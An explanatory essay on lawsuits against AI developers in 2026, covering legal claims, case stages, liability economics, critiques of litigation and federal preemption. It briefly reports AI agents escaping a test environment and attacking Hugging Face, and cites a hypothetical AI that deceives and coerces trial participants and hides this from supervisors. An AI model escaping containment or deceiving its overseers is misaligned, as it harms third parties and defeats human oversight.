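# Lawsuits as a check on AI developers: what they can enforce and what distorts them

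## What a lawsuit against an AI developer can enforce

A plaintiff who sues an AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google asks a court to make the company pay for a harm, keep a promise or stop doing something. The plaintiffs so far include a founder, state attorneys general (the states' chief law officers, usually elected), users and their families, advocacy groups and competitors. Most have sued in American courts, so most of the relevant law is American. It is still unclear whether such lawsuits can hold a developer to what it has said about safety and its own purpose.

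The number of suits rose steeply in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more states did so on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on November 16. Some of these plaintiffs rely on an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (programs that do multi-step tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Others cite ordinary conversations with ChatGPT that they allege ended in suicide, violence or delusion.

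### Two kinds of commitment

A mission commitment is a developer's binding or public promise about its purpose, such as a nonprofit charter or a clause in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI made one when it started as a nonprofit in 2015. Its business is now run by OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation remains alongside it.

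A safety commitment is a developer's promise about how it will test, contain, monitor or release its models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke such a promise. He alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

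AI developers usually put their mission commitments in documents with legal force, but the law lets only a few people enforce those documents. They usually make safety commitments in public blog posts, policies and interviews. A contract requires an exchange, and a company that publicly describes its testing practices has usually exchanged nothing with the reader. So in most cases neither kind of promise creates a right to sue by itself, and the plaintiff has to find an existing legal claim that fits the broken promise.

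The October suits show what the fitting does to a promise. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states point to OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and to an unfulfilled pledge to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research. That is one mission commitment and one safety commitment, and the states use both in the same way, as parts of a false front that made ChatGPT look safer than it was. A state that wins on this theory has proved that OpenAI misled consumers. It has not thereby won an order to hand over the computing power or to restore the nonprofit. (OpenAI's reply, in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), was that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.)

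### The claims available

Seven claims do most of the work:

- Breach of charitable trust: the people in charge of property given for a public purpose used it for something else.
- Breach of a director's duty: a director failed to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation or, in a public benefit corporation, failed to balance profit with the stated purpose.
- Securities fraud: a company or its officers knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something that mattered to the decision to buy or sell.
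- Deceptive practice: a business misled consumers, or was likely to, in breach of a state consumer protection statute.
- Negligence: the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so injured a person or damaged property.
- Product liability: the maker or seller of a defective product answers for the injuries it causes, in some states even if the maker was careful.
- Public nuisance: the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares, and a court can order the interference abated.

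Claims for breach of charitable trust or director's duty are best suited to enforcing a mission commitment. Securities fraud and deceptive practice claims depend on whether a statement was misleading, so they can be used to enforce a promise of either kind. Securities fraud should matter more as developers sell shares to the public, and Anthropic filed an amended registration statement for that purpose on November 10, 2026. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broader than the usual deception statute because it covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta and a group of nonprofits rely on it.

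Negligence, product liability and nuisance claims depend on harm or danger, so a developer's promise is only evidence, though it can be good evidence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. So if most developers adopt a voluntary practice, courts can use it to judge a developer that drops it, even if no statute requires it.

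The same article describes a hypothetical case in which researchers at an AI company prompt a model to write a computer worm while testing its capabilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the containment measures and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought the company could plausibly be liable in negligence. They were less sure about product liability, because courts had rarely decided whether software is a "product" and had mostly said no unless it came inside a physical object. They also thought courts might disagree about which injuries from an AI system a developer could have foreseen, which matters because defendants are usually not liable in negligence for unforeseeable injuries.

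### The stages of a civil case

A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts, the legal claims and the court order it wants. The complaint is normally public from the first day, but it gives only the plaintiff's side. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes without first-hand knowledge. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits draw heavily on what the developers have published. They cite Anthropic's warning, in its registration statement, that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Such a complaint can collect and publicize what is already known, but it cannot force a company to disclose anything new.

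The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (the nearest equivalent in California's state courts is a demurrer). The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Many cases end at this stage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on June 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not let it do so again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

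This stage helps oversight by producing a ruling on the law. The judge may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, whether an advocacy group has standing (the legal right to bring the claim), or whether the plaintiff missed the statute of limitations (the deadline for suing). A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has not yet proved anything, which news reports sometimes fail to make clear.

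Discovery comes next, and in it each side can compel documents and sworn testimony. Before then, a private plaintiff mostly has to work with leaks, public statements and its own records, so discovery is its best chance to learn what a developer's staff knew about a model and when. The public may not see this material, because a judge can issue a protective order that keeps it confidential. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts.

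A trial tests the evidence in open court, under oath and cross-examination, and ends in findings or a verdict. In California, a judge decides UCL claims without a jury. But a jury heard Musk's suit over OpenAI's departure from its original form and rejected his $150 billion case in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A plaintiff can lose on a narrow point, such as having sued too late, in which case the verdict doesn't settle whether the defendant behaved well.

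If the plaintiff wins, the court chooses a remedy. Damages compensate the injured, and civil penalties go to the state. Both make the company pay for past conduct but leave it to work out what to change. An injunction orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and an abatement order requires it to end a nuisance. The type of claim limits which remedies are available. For example, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a private plaintiff can seek an injunction or the return of money but not damages, and only government lawyers can collect civil penalties.

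The loser can appeal. Appellate judges review the legal rulings and mostly accept the facts found at trial. Their published opinions bind the courts below them, so one family's case can set the rule for a whole state. But a tort claim (a claim for wrongful injury, such as negligence) often takes several years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues.

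The parties can settle at any point, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims do end that way. A settlement can include changes to a product that a judge might never have ordered. It sets no precedent, however, and the terms may stay secret even from people with a direct interest in them. Musk's company sued Apple and OpenAI together, and Apple settled. OpenAI, still a defendant, asked to see the terms, and the judge refused, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). (SpaceXAI is the newer name of xAI.)

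### Why attorney general suits count as lawsuits

A suit by a state can look like regulation. The plaintiff is a public officer who acts for the public and need not have been injured. An attorney general can also use an investigative subpoena to demand documents before suing. Attorneys general supervise charities too, which matters when a company has a nonprofit parent.

A regulator writes standards in advance, checks whether companies meet them and sometimes decides who may operate at all. Bonta has none of those powers over OpenAI in this case. He is suing under the UCL and the state's nuisance statute, which apply to businesses of every sort, and he has to persuade a judge that OpenAI broke them. His case goes through the same stages as a family's lawsuit, and OpenAI can move to dismiss it, take discovery from the state and appeal. The difference between a lawsuit and regulation is smaller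 when a state enforces a statute written for AI, because the legislature has already done some of a regulator's work.

### The main suits in December 2026

Lawsuits can also push developers toward less caution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that in September 2026 AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users allege that this agreement to slow down, which resembles a safety commitment, restrained competition.

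Nonprofits are asking a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Users and families have brought the largest number of cases, and a San Francisco court is handling their suits against OpenAI together. There were 33 of these suits on December 1, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

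| Plaintiff and defendant | Claim | Remedy sought | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Abandoning the original nonprofit mission | $150 billion | Jury rejected it, May 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | UCL, public nuisance | Abatement, injunction, civil penalties | Filed November 16, 2026; pending |
| Florida, Texas and eight other states v. OpenAI | Mainly deceptive claims about safety | Orders and penalties under state consumer law | Filed June and October 2026; pending in separate state courts |
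| Users and families v. OpenAI (33 coordinated suits) | Negligence and related claims | Mainly damages | Pending in San Francisco |
| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | UCL | Injunction against new frontier models | Filed November 12, 2026; pending |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Theft of trade secrets | Damages and an injunction | Dismissed June 15, 2026 |
| Musk's companies v. Apple and OpenAI | Antitrust | Damages | Apple settled; OpenAI still a defendant in September 2026 |

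Courts have ruled for or against a plaintiff's case in only two of these seven rows, and OpenAI won both. All the claims about developers' conduct by California, the other states, the families and the nonprofits are still allegations.

Some observers conclude from this record that courts already work as a check on AI developers, because the threat of liability and the facts that come out in litigation change how developers behave. Others think courts regulate poorly, because they usually act after the harm, only on the disputes plaintiffs bring, and with judges who are not experts in AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues think lawsuits should fill the gap until there is a statute and a regulator, and then back up their rules.

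## The view that lawsuits are a working check

People who think lawsuits already hold AI developers in check usually argue first that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law applied to those developers from the start, whereas a new law can't be enforced until a legislature passes it. Lena Kempe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, made this argument in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). The title refers to an order in which President Trump sought to displace state AI regulations. "Even as Washington pulls back on AI regulation, the courts won't," she wrote.

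Her main example is the May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. A federal court in Florida treated the company's language model as a product and let the product liability claims go ahead. It also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied essential computing infrastructure. A year earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product. The law moved quickly without legislation, although one trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't bind other courts.

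Private plaintiffs also bring their own money and lawyers. An agency can pursue only as many cases as its budget allows, but the families behind the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI did not have to wait for an official to decide that their cases were worth the expense. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company may find it harder to lobby many courts in many states than a single agency. They also think courts can adapt faster in one respect: a judge or jury decides what reasonable care required in the case at hand, so nobody has to rewrite a rule each time the technology changes. (They would still choose regulation if they had to pick one.)

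In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, describes AI risk as a negative externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on other people. The developer collects the revenue from a new model, while strangers bear part of the risk. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm, and the developer knows its own models better than a regulator does and can look for the cheapest way to make them safer. Weil also considers a tax on risk. Such a tax suits carbon dioxide because each ton adds about the same amount to climate risk, but nobody can measure the risk of a training run that way. A court can wait until harm occurs and charge the developer for it.

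### Shavell's four conditions

The economics behind this argument long predates the current AI industry. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with setting safety rules in advance as ways to control accidents. It identifies four factors that determine which works better.

- **Who knows the risk.** If the company knows more than the state about its dangers and the available precautions, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precaution to the company.
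- **Ability to pay.** A company that could not pay for all the harm it might do has no financial reason to prevent the part it could not pay for. This favors regulation.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** A company that expects some victims never to sue will also take too little care, which again favors regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts and lawyers cost money mainly after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also spends money checking companies that would never have hurt anyone. This usually favors liability.

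In the working paper behind the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability should be the main control on the activities typical of tort cases, and that the state should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, since a chatbot that gives one user dangerous advice resembles an ordinary product accident, while an agent that attacks computers across the world resembles an industrial disaster. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is often best.

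The condition on administrative cost supports lawsuits less than it first appears to. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that getting one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They concluded that product liability is often not worth its cost, especially where market forces and regulation are already strong. This is a serious objection to some suits over consumer chatbots, since users who dislike a product can leave it. The objection is weaker when a product harms third parties such as Hugging Face, which could not have protected itself from the attack by switching to another chatbot.

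### Getting at what the company knows

Shavell's knowledge condition favors liability because the company knows most about the risk. But the company can keep that knowledge to itself, and then victims may not realize they have a claim and an agency may not realize it needs a rule. Wendy Wagner, in *When All Else Fails* (2006), thinks litigation is most useful in these cases. She argues that when manufacturers conceal the information needed to evaluate a product, tort litigation is "sometimes the only way to encourage product safety".

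Lawsuits work as a check through discovery, which a plaintiff can use before any agency suspects a problem. If the material becomes public, regulators can use it too. The Center for Progressive Reform makes a similar argument about medicines, citing a medical journal's finding that the US drug regulator often acts on labels several years after the evidence emerges. The tobacco suits are the best-known precedent for discovery bringing out internal documents.

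Wagner's argument depends on developers having records for plaintiffs to discover. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under negligence law a developer may avoid investigating or documenting its models' risks, because a plaintiff could later use the record to show that the developer knew about them. They suggest that a legislature could require companies to keep such records, or replace negligence with strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would make it less useful for a developer to appear ignorant, but it probably would not remove the problem entirely, because a record of known danger could still increase any punitive damages (damages beyond compensation, meant to punish and deter).

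### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a developer can spend $40 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $50 million in expected harm each year (0.5% of $10 billion). If the developer always has to pay for the harm it causes, the precaution also saves the developer that $50 million, so it will spend the $40 million out of self-interest, even if no official knows that the precaution exists.

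If only half of such harms end in liability, the developer's expected saving falls to $25 million, so it skips a precaution that would have left society $10 million a year better off. Harms can go unpaid in many ways. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who steals a bank login with an AI system's help, and whose victim may never learn that AI was involved. Other victims sue too late, or each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

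Doubling the damages restores the incentive. The developer now faces a $20 billion award half the time, so the precaution again saves it $50 million. In general, the court should divide the harm by the chance that the developer will be held liable. If that chance is one in ten, the damages should be ten times the harm.

This multiplier stops working when an award exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer can pay at most $5 billion, an award of $10 billion or $100 billion costs it no more than an award of $5 billion. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. If it is held liable in half of cases, the precaution saves it only $12.5 million. Even if it were held liable every time, the saving would be $25 million, well below the cost of the precaution.

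| Chance of liability | Award | Most the developer can pay | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it spend $40 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $10 billion | $10 billion or more | $50 million | Yes |
| 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion or more | $25 million | No |
| 50% | $20 billion | $20 billion or more | $50 million | Yes |
| 50% | $20 billion | $5 billion | $12.5 million | No |
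| 100% | Any award above $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 million | No |

With a 50% chance of liability, the precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if a court would award at least $16 billion and the developer could pay that much.

These sums assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution the court requires owes nothing if the harm happens anyway. So the precaution would remove its whole expected liability rather than half of it. With a 50% chance of liability and a $10 billion award, that is worth $50 million, and the developer takes the precaution without any multiplier. (If it can pay only $5 billion, the saving is $25 million and it still doesn't.)

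But negligence has this effect only for precautions that a court would recognize as missing. Weil thinks this makes negligence a poor fit for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe and the standard of reasonable care mainly requires well-established practices. Under strict liability, a developer also saves money by inventing a precaution that no court has heard of. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful work, since AI also benefits people who don't pay for it. Weil proposes subsidizing those benefits directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

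American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges are generally reluctant to add activities to the list, so he may need a legislature to do it.

This arithmetic also depends on what the developer believes. Suppose its managers think the yearly chance of the harm is 0.1%, not 1%, and that the precaution would halve it. They then expect the precaution to save only $5 million, so they skip it even if the company is certain to be sued and able to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a version of the winner's curse, in which the companies that release models most eagerly are those that most underestimate the danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the race for market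 share and the possibility of a government bailout may also leave a developer too careless despite liability.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

The theory is weakest where the stakes are highest, because a company can pay only so much. Weil accepts this. In the magazine Noema, he considers an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to guard against even greater harm. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to sue in.

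So Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the victims would receive punitive damages based on that possible catastrophe. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* calls this pulling the expected liability forward.

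His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, or $20 million in punitive damages for each participant.

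The example leaves out that the developer pays only if the near miss happens. If deployments like this one had a one in ten chance of producing such a case, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the catastrophic risk it had created. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The award would have to be $20 billion to achieve that. The rarer the near miss, the larger the award has to be, and the developer may not be able to pay that either.

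Existing doctrine is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in an AI case. They are also reluctant, out of concern for due process, to make the punitive part a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive part is 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness themselves, but he says only that some precedents support such high multiples. He also concedes that the chance of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, but thinks a jury would be better placed to do so than a regulator, because it would already have seen how the system failed.

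The more basic weakness is that some catastrophes may come without warning. If developers expect no near misses, the threat of paying for one will not change what they do. The cheapest ways of preventing small harms may also do little to prevent large ones. Weil doubts that either problem is likely. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss he had in mind, which is some evidence for his view that catastrophes are likely to be preceded by warnings. But the governments and nonprofits that cite the attack in their lawsuits are mostly asking for injunctions and civil penalties, so no court has yet had to put a dollar value on the risk of a catastrophe.

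Weil thinks litigation may be too slow to tell developers in advance what they will owe, so he wants legislatures to establish strict liability and the new punitive damages by statute, rather than leaving this to judges alone. This weakens much of the case that lawsuits can act sooner than regulation. Courts can enforce ordinary negligence law today, but the liability rules designed for catastrophic risk would probably have to wait for the same legislatures that have been slow to regulate.

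### Who could pay

The largest developers are no longer close to judgment-proof for a harm of $10 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and its share offering in November 2026 raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $5 billion limit in the arithmetic better describes a smaller company, such as Character.AI, which declared bankruptcy in October.

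A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $1 billion a year to society. But a developer that could pay at most $200 billion would save no more than $200 million a year by taking it. The developer would reject the precaution if it cost more than that, however much a court could award.

Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would want evidence of safety before it sold a policy, and the developer would pay for the risk as soon as it deployed the system. So far, insurance covers little of what developers might owe. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its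 $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Anthropic warns that insurers, perhaps even all of them together, may be unable to cover the worst case. The warning appears in the registration statement that the four nonprofits cite, which Anthropic first published on October 26, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from suits by investors, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely the worst case is. It still matters for Weil's proposal, under which a developer that can neither buy the required policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself cannot deploy. If Anthropic is right about the insurers, requiring developers to cover the full catastrophic risk could effectively ban some models, and a lower requirement would leave part of the risk with the public.

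Insurers also might not make developers more careful. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never became able to check their customers' security well enough to discipline them, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, is more hopeful. He thinks a specialized insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, could reduce catastrophic risk if it covered only a few major companies, but he does not expect the market to produce one without a carefully designed legal mandate.

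## The view that courts are a poor regulator

Weil's proposals would let judges and juries decide how much risk a developer may impose on others. Critics of this kind of litigation think courts are the wrong place to make that decision, and their arguments long predate lawsuits over chatbots.

Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, brought together case studies of suits over cigarettes, guns, lead paint, breast implants and managed health care. The complaint is that plaintiffs used the threat of enormous damages to make companies accept new policies, which the two sides negotiated between themselves. The public had less say than it has in ordinary regulation, and no step in the process required anyone to check whether the bargain was good for society. (Voters can remove most attorneys general, but one who settles a case need not publish a proposal first or answer comments on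 it.)

Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, distinguish regulating through lawsuits from ordinary law enforcement. The Environmental Protection Agency is enforcing a clean-air rule if it sues General Motors over what the rule means, but it is regulating if it sues every large carmaker to make them all build different cars next year. An agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments, stay within the powers that the legislature gave it and defend the rule in court against anyone affected. An agency that gets the same rule through a settlement avoids most of these requirements. Judges like settlements and examine them less closely than contested claims, and nobody in the courtroom criticizes the terms because both sides want approval.

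Their main example is diesel engines. The EPA tested truck engines in a laboratory under a fixed sequence of speeds and loads, and it defined its emission limits by that test. Manufacturers programmed their engines to run cleanly under test conditions and to save fuel on the road, where they emitted more nitrogen oxides. By the late 1990s the EPA needed lower emissions, but it had recently changed the standard, and Congress required each standard to last at least three model years. So in 1998 it sued all the companies making these engines in the United States for using illegal "defeat devices" and announced that it would not certify engines with the disputed programming for the next model year. A company that fought the case risked having no engines to sell, and the manufacturers settled.

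Morriss and colleagues argue that the EPA used a lawsuit to get around a limit set by Congress. They point out that the agency had known about the programming for years and had approved the engines anyway. But the manufacturers had built engines that passed the test and polluted on the road, and many people would want a regulator to be able to sue over that.

The 1998 tobacco settlement illustrates two further complaints. It worked like a tax on future cigarette sales, though no attorney general has the power to impose one. Viscusi and Hersch, in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found that each state's share of the money depended strongly on its smoking-related medical costs, but also on political factors. The settlement also bound only the companies that signed it, so new cigarette makers entered the market and undercut them.

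By this definition, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are not yet regulating by litigation, because they sued one developer and not most of the industry. They could still come close. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. If OpenAI settled with all eight, it might well accept a single set of product rules that no legislature had voted on. Any expensive rule would then favor developers that had not signed. The four nonprofits' suit fits the definition better because it is against five of the largest developers.

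The criticism that nobody weighs costs and benefits is fair for settlements but too strong for negligence cases that go to trial, where the court has to compare the risk with the burden of the precaution the defendant didn't take. But the court considers one injury at a time, and the people who benefit from the product are not parties to the case.

### Why AI may suit courts badly

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) applies the critique to AI, in response to the *Garcia* case against Character.AI. Its main concern is that judges without deep technical expertise will shape AI development in ways they did not intend, when nobody agrees on what reasonable care is. Judges and juries already decide cases about surgery and aircraft with the help of expert witnesses, but those experts can usually point to settled professional practice, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

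Courts are also slow compared with the technology. Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose mother brought *Garcia*, died in February 2024. The ruling that let most of the case go ahead came 15 months later. A final judgment can take years more, and by then the developer has usually replaced the model several times. An order to fix the old model would be useless, although a ruling on what a developer must test before release would still apply to newer models.

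Conflicting state rules are another problem because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest rule everywhere or build different versions. AI Frontiers makes this argument mainly about statutes. More than 1,000 AI-related bills were under consideration in mid-2025, most of them in the states. Legal costs would fall hardest on small developers, and companies might produce paperwork instead of improving safety. Lawsuits can create the same conflict. The eight states filed separately, so eight judges could interpret similar consumer protection laws differently.

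Finally, liability can make people too careful. In the 1990s the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart patients and found that limits on malpractice liability, such as caps on damages, reduced medical spending without affecting patients' health. This suggests that doctors had been ordering treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. An AI developer might similarly delay a useful medical model, make it refuse ordinary questions, or discourage staff from writing down safety concerns. The comparison has limits, because patients and insurers mostly pay for a doctor's unnecessary tests, whereas a developer that withholds a product gives up its own revenue.

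### A single national rule

People who hold this view want different replacements. Morriss and colleagues want legislatures and agencies to make the rules, although they also distrust agencies and mainly value the limits on them. Viscusi's contributors want more public scrutiny of what plaintiffs' lawyers earn, and competitive bidding for the legal work whenever a government sues. AI Frontiers calls for Congress to prevent fifty different state regimes.

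President Trump's answer was Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told several agencies to act against state AI laws in the meantime:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court.
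- The Commerce Department was to list the "onerous" ones and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

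Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption, and a president cannot do it alone. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the Task Force does not by itself change any company's obligations, because Congress has passed no statute that expressly preempts state AI laws. The government therefore has to persuade judges that each state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

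The Justice Department set up the Task Force on January 9, 2026. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, and the state agreed not to enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's legislature then repealed the disputed provision, Stateline reported. The state backed down without a court ruling that it had exceeded its powers, though some supporters count this as the Task Force's first win. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI in a second case, over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

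The other agencies moved more slowly. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechFreedom, noted in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the Commerce Department still had not published the list due in March. The FTC was also late, but it proposed a policy statement in July. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency reasons that consumers expect truthful answers, so a state that requires ideologically distorted ones may be requiring deception. That theory could undermine laws about bias, but it has little bearing on a suit like California's, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing.

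The Task Force uses lawsuits to pursue a national policy that Congress has declined to enact, and this approach has some of the weaknesses that critics see in litigation. Jung, who thinks preemption should be left to Congress, writes that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and are likely to be long and complex.

### The attempts in Congress

Congress has considered preemption repeatedly since mid-2025, and none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

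| Proposal | What it would do | Outcome or last reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium, backed by Senator Ted Cruz (2025) | Stop states from enforcing a wide range of AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Provision for the annual defense bill (November 2025) | Preempt state laws on AI risks | Congress left it out |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn | Preempt state laws that conflict with the bill | Draft, March 2026 |
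| Great American AI Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Impose federal duties on catastrophic risk; bar state rules on model development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models; override state AI laws | In negotiation, September 2026 |

The bipartisan Obernolte–Trahan draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft met opposition. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft as a basis for talks, and Anthropic argued that any preemption should be narrow.

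The Senate draft goes further toward creating a regulator. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would owe a duty of care and the federal government could stop a release. That power would address the complaint that courts act too late, which a ban on state laws alone would not do.

Most state attorneys general oppose preemption, including many Republicans. In November 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general from states and territories wrote to Congress against the defense bill provision, arguing that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states need to use existing laws and develop new ones. California Attorney General Bonta welcomed federal action but said states must be able to protect residents "while those efforts are ongoing" (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand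 Up*, 2025). Attorneys general also told the FCC that it has no authority to preempt state AI laws, according to the National Law Review. Those who commented on the FTC's proposal wrote that it wrongly implied that state and federal AI laws cannot coexist (State Attorneys General, 2026).

They respond to the charge of inconsistency essentially by arguing that some protection now is better than uniform protection later. This is a good answer while Congress has passed nothing. It would be weaker if a federal law set real safety duties, because fifty sets of state rules would then add cost without filling an obvious gap.

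### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Another proposal, which lawyers call a safe harbor, would keep liability but excuse developers who meet set conditions. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would have protected developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems, if the developers published certain documentation about their models. Neither bill passed in 2025.

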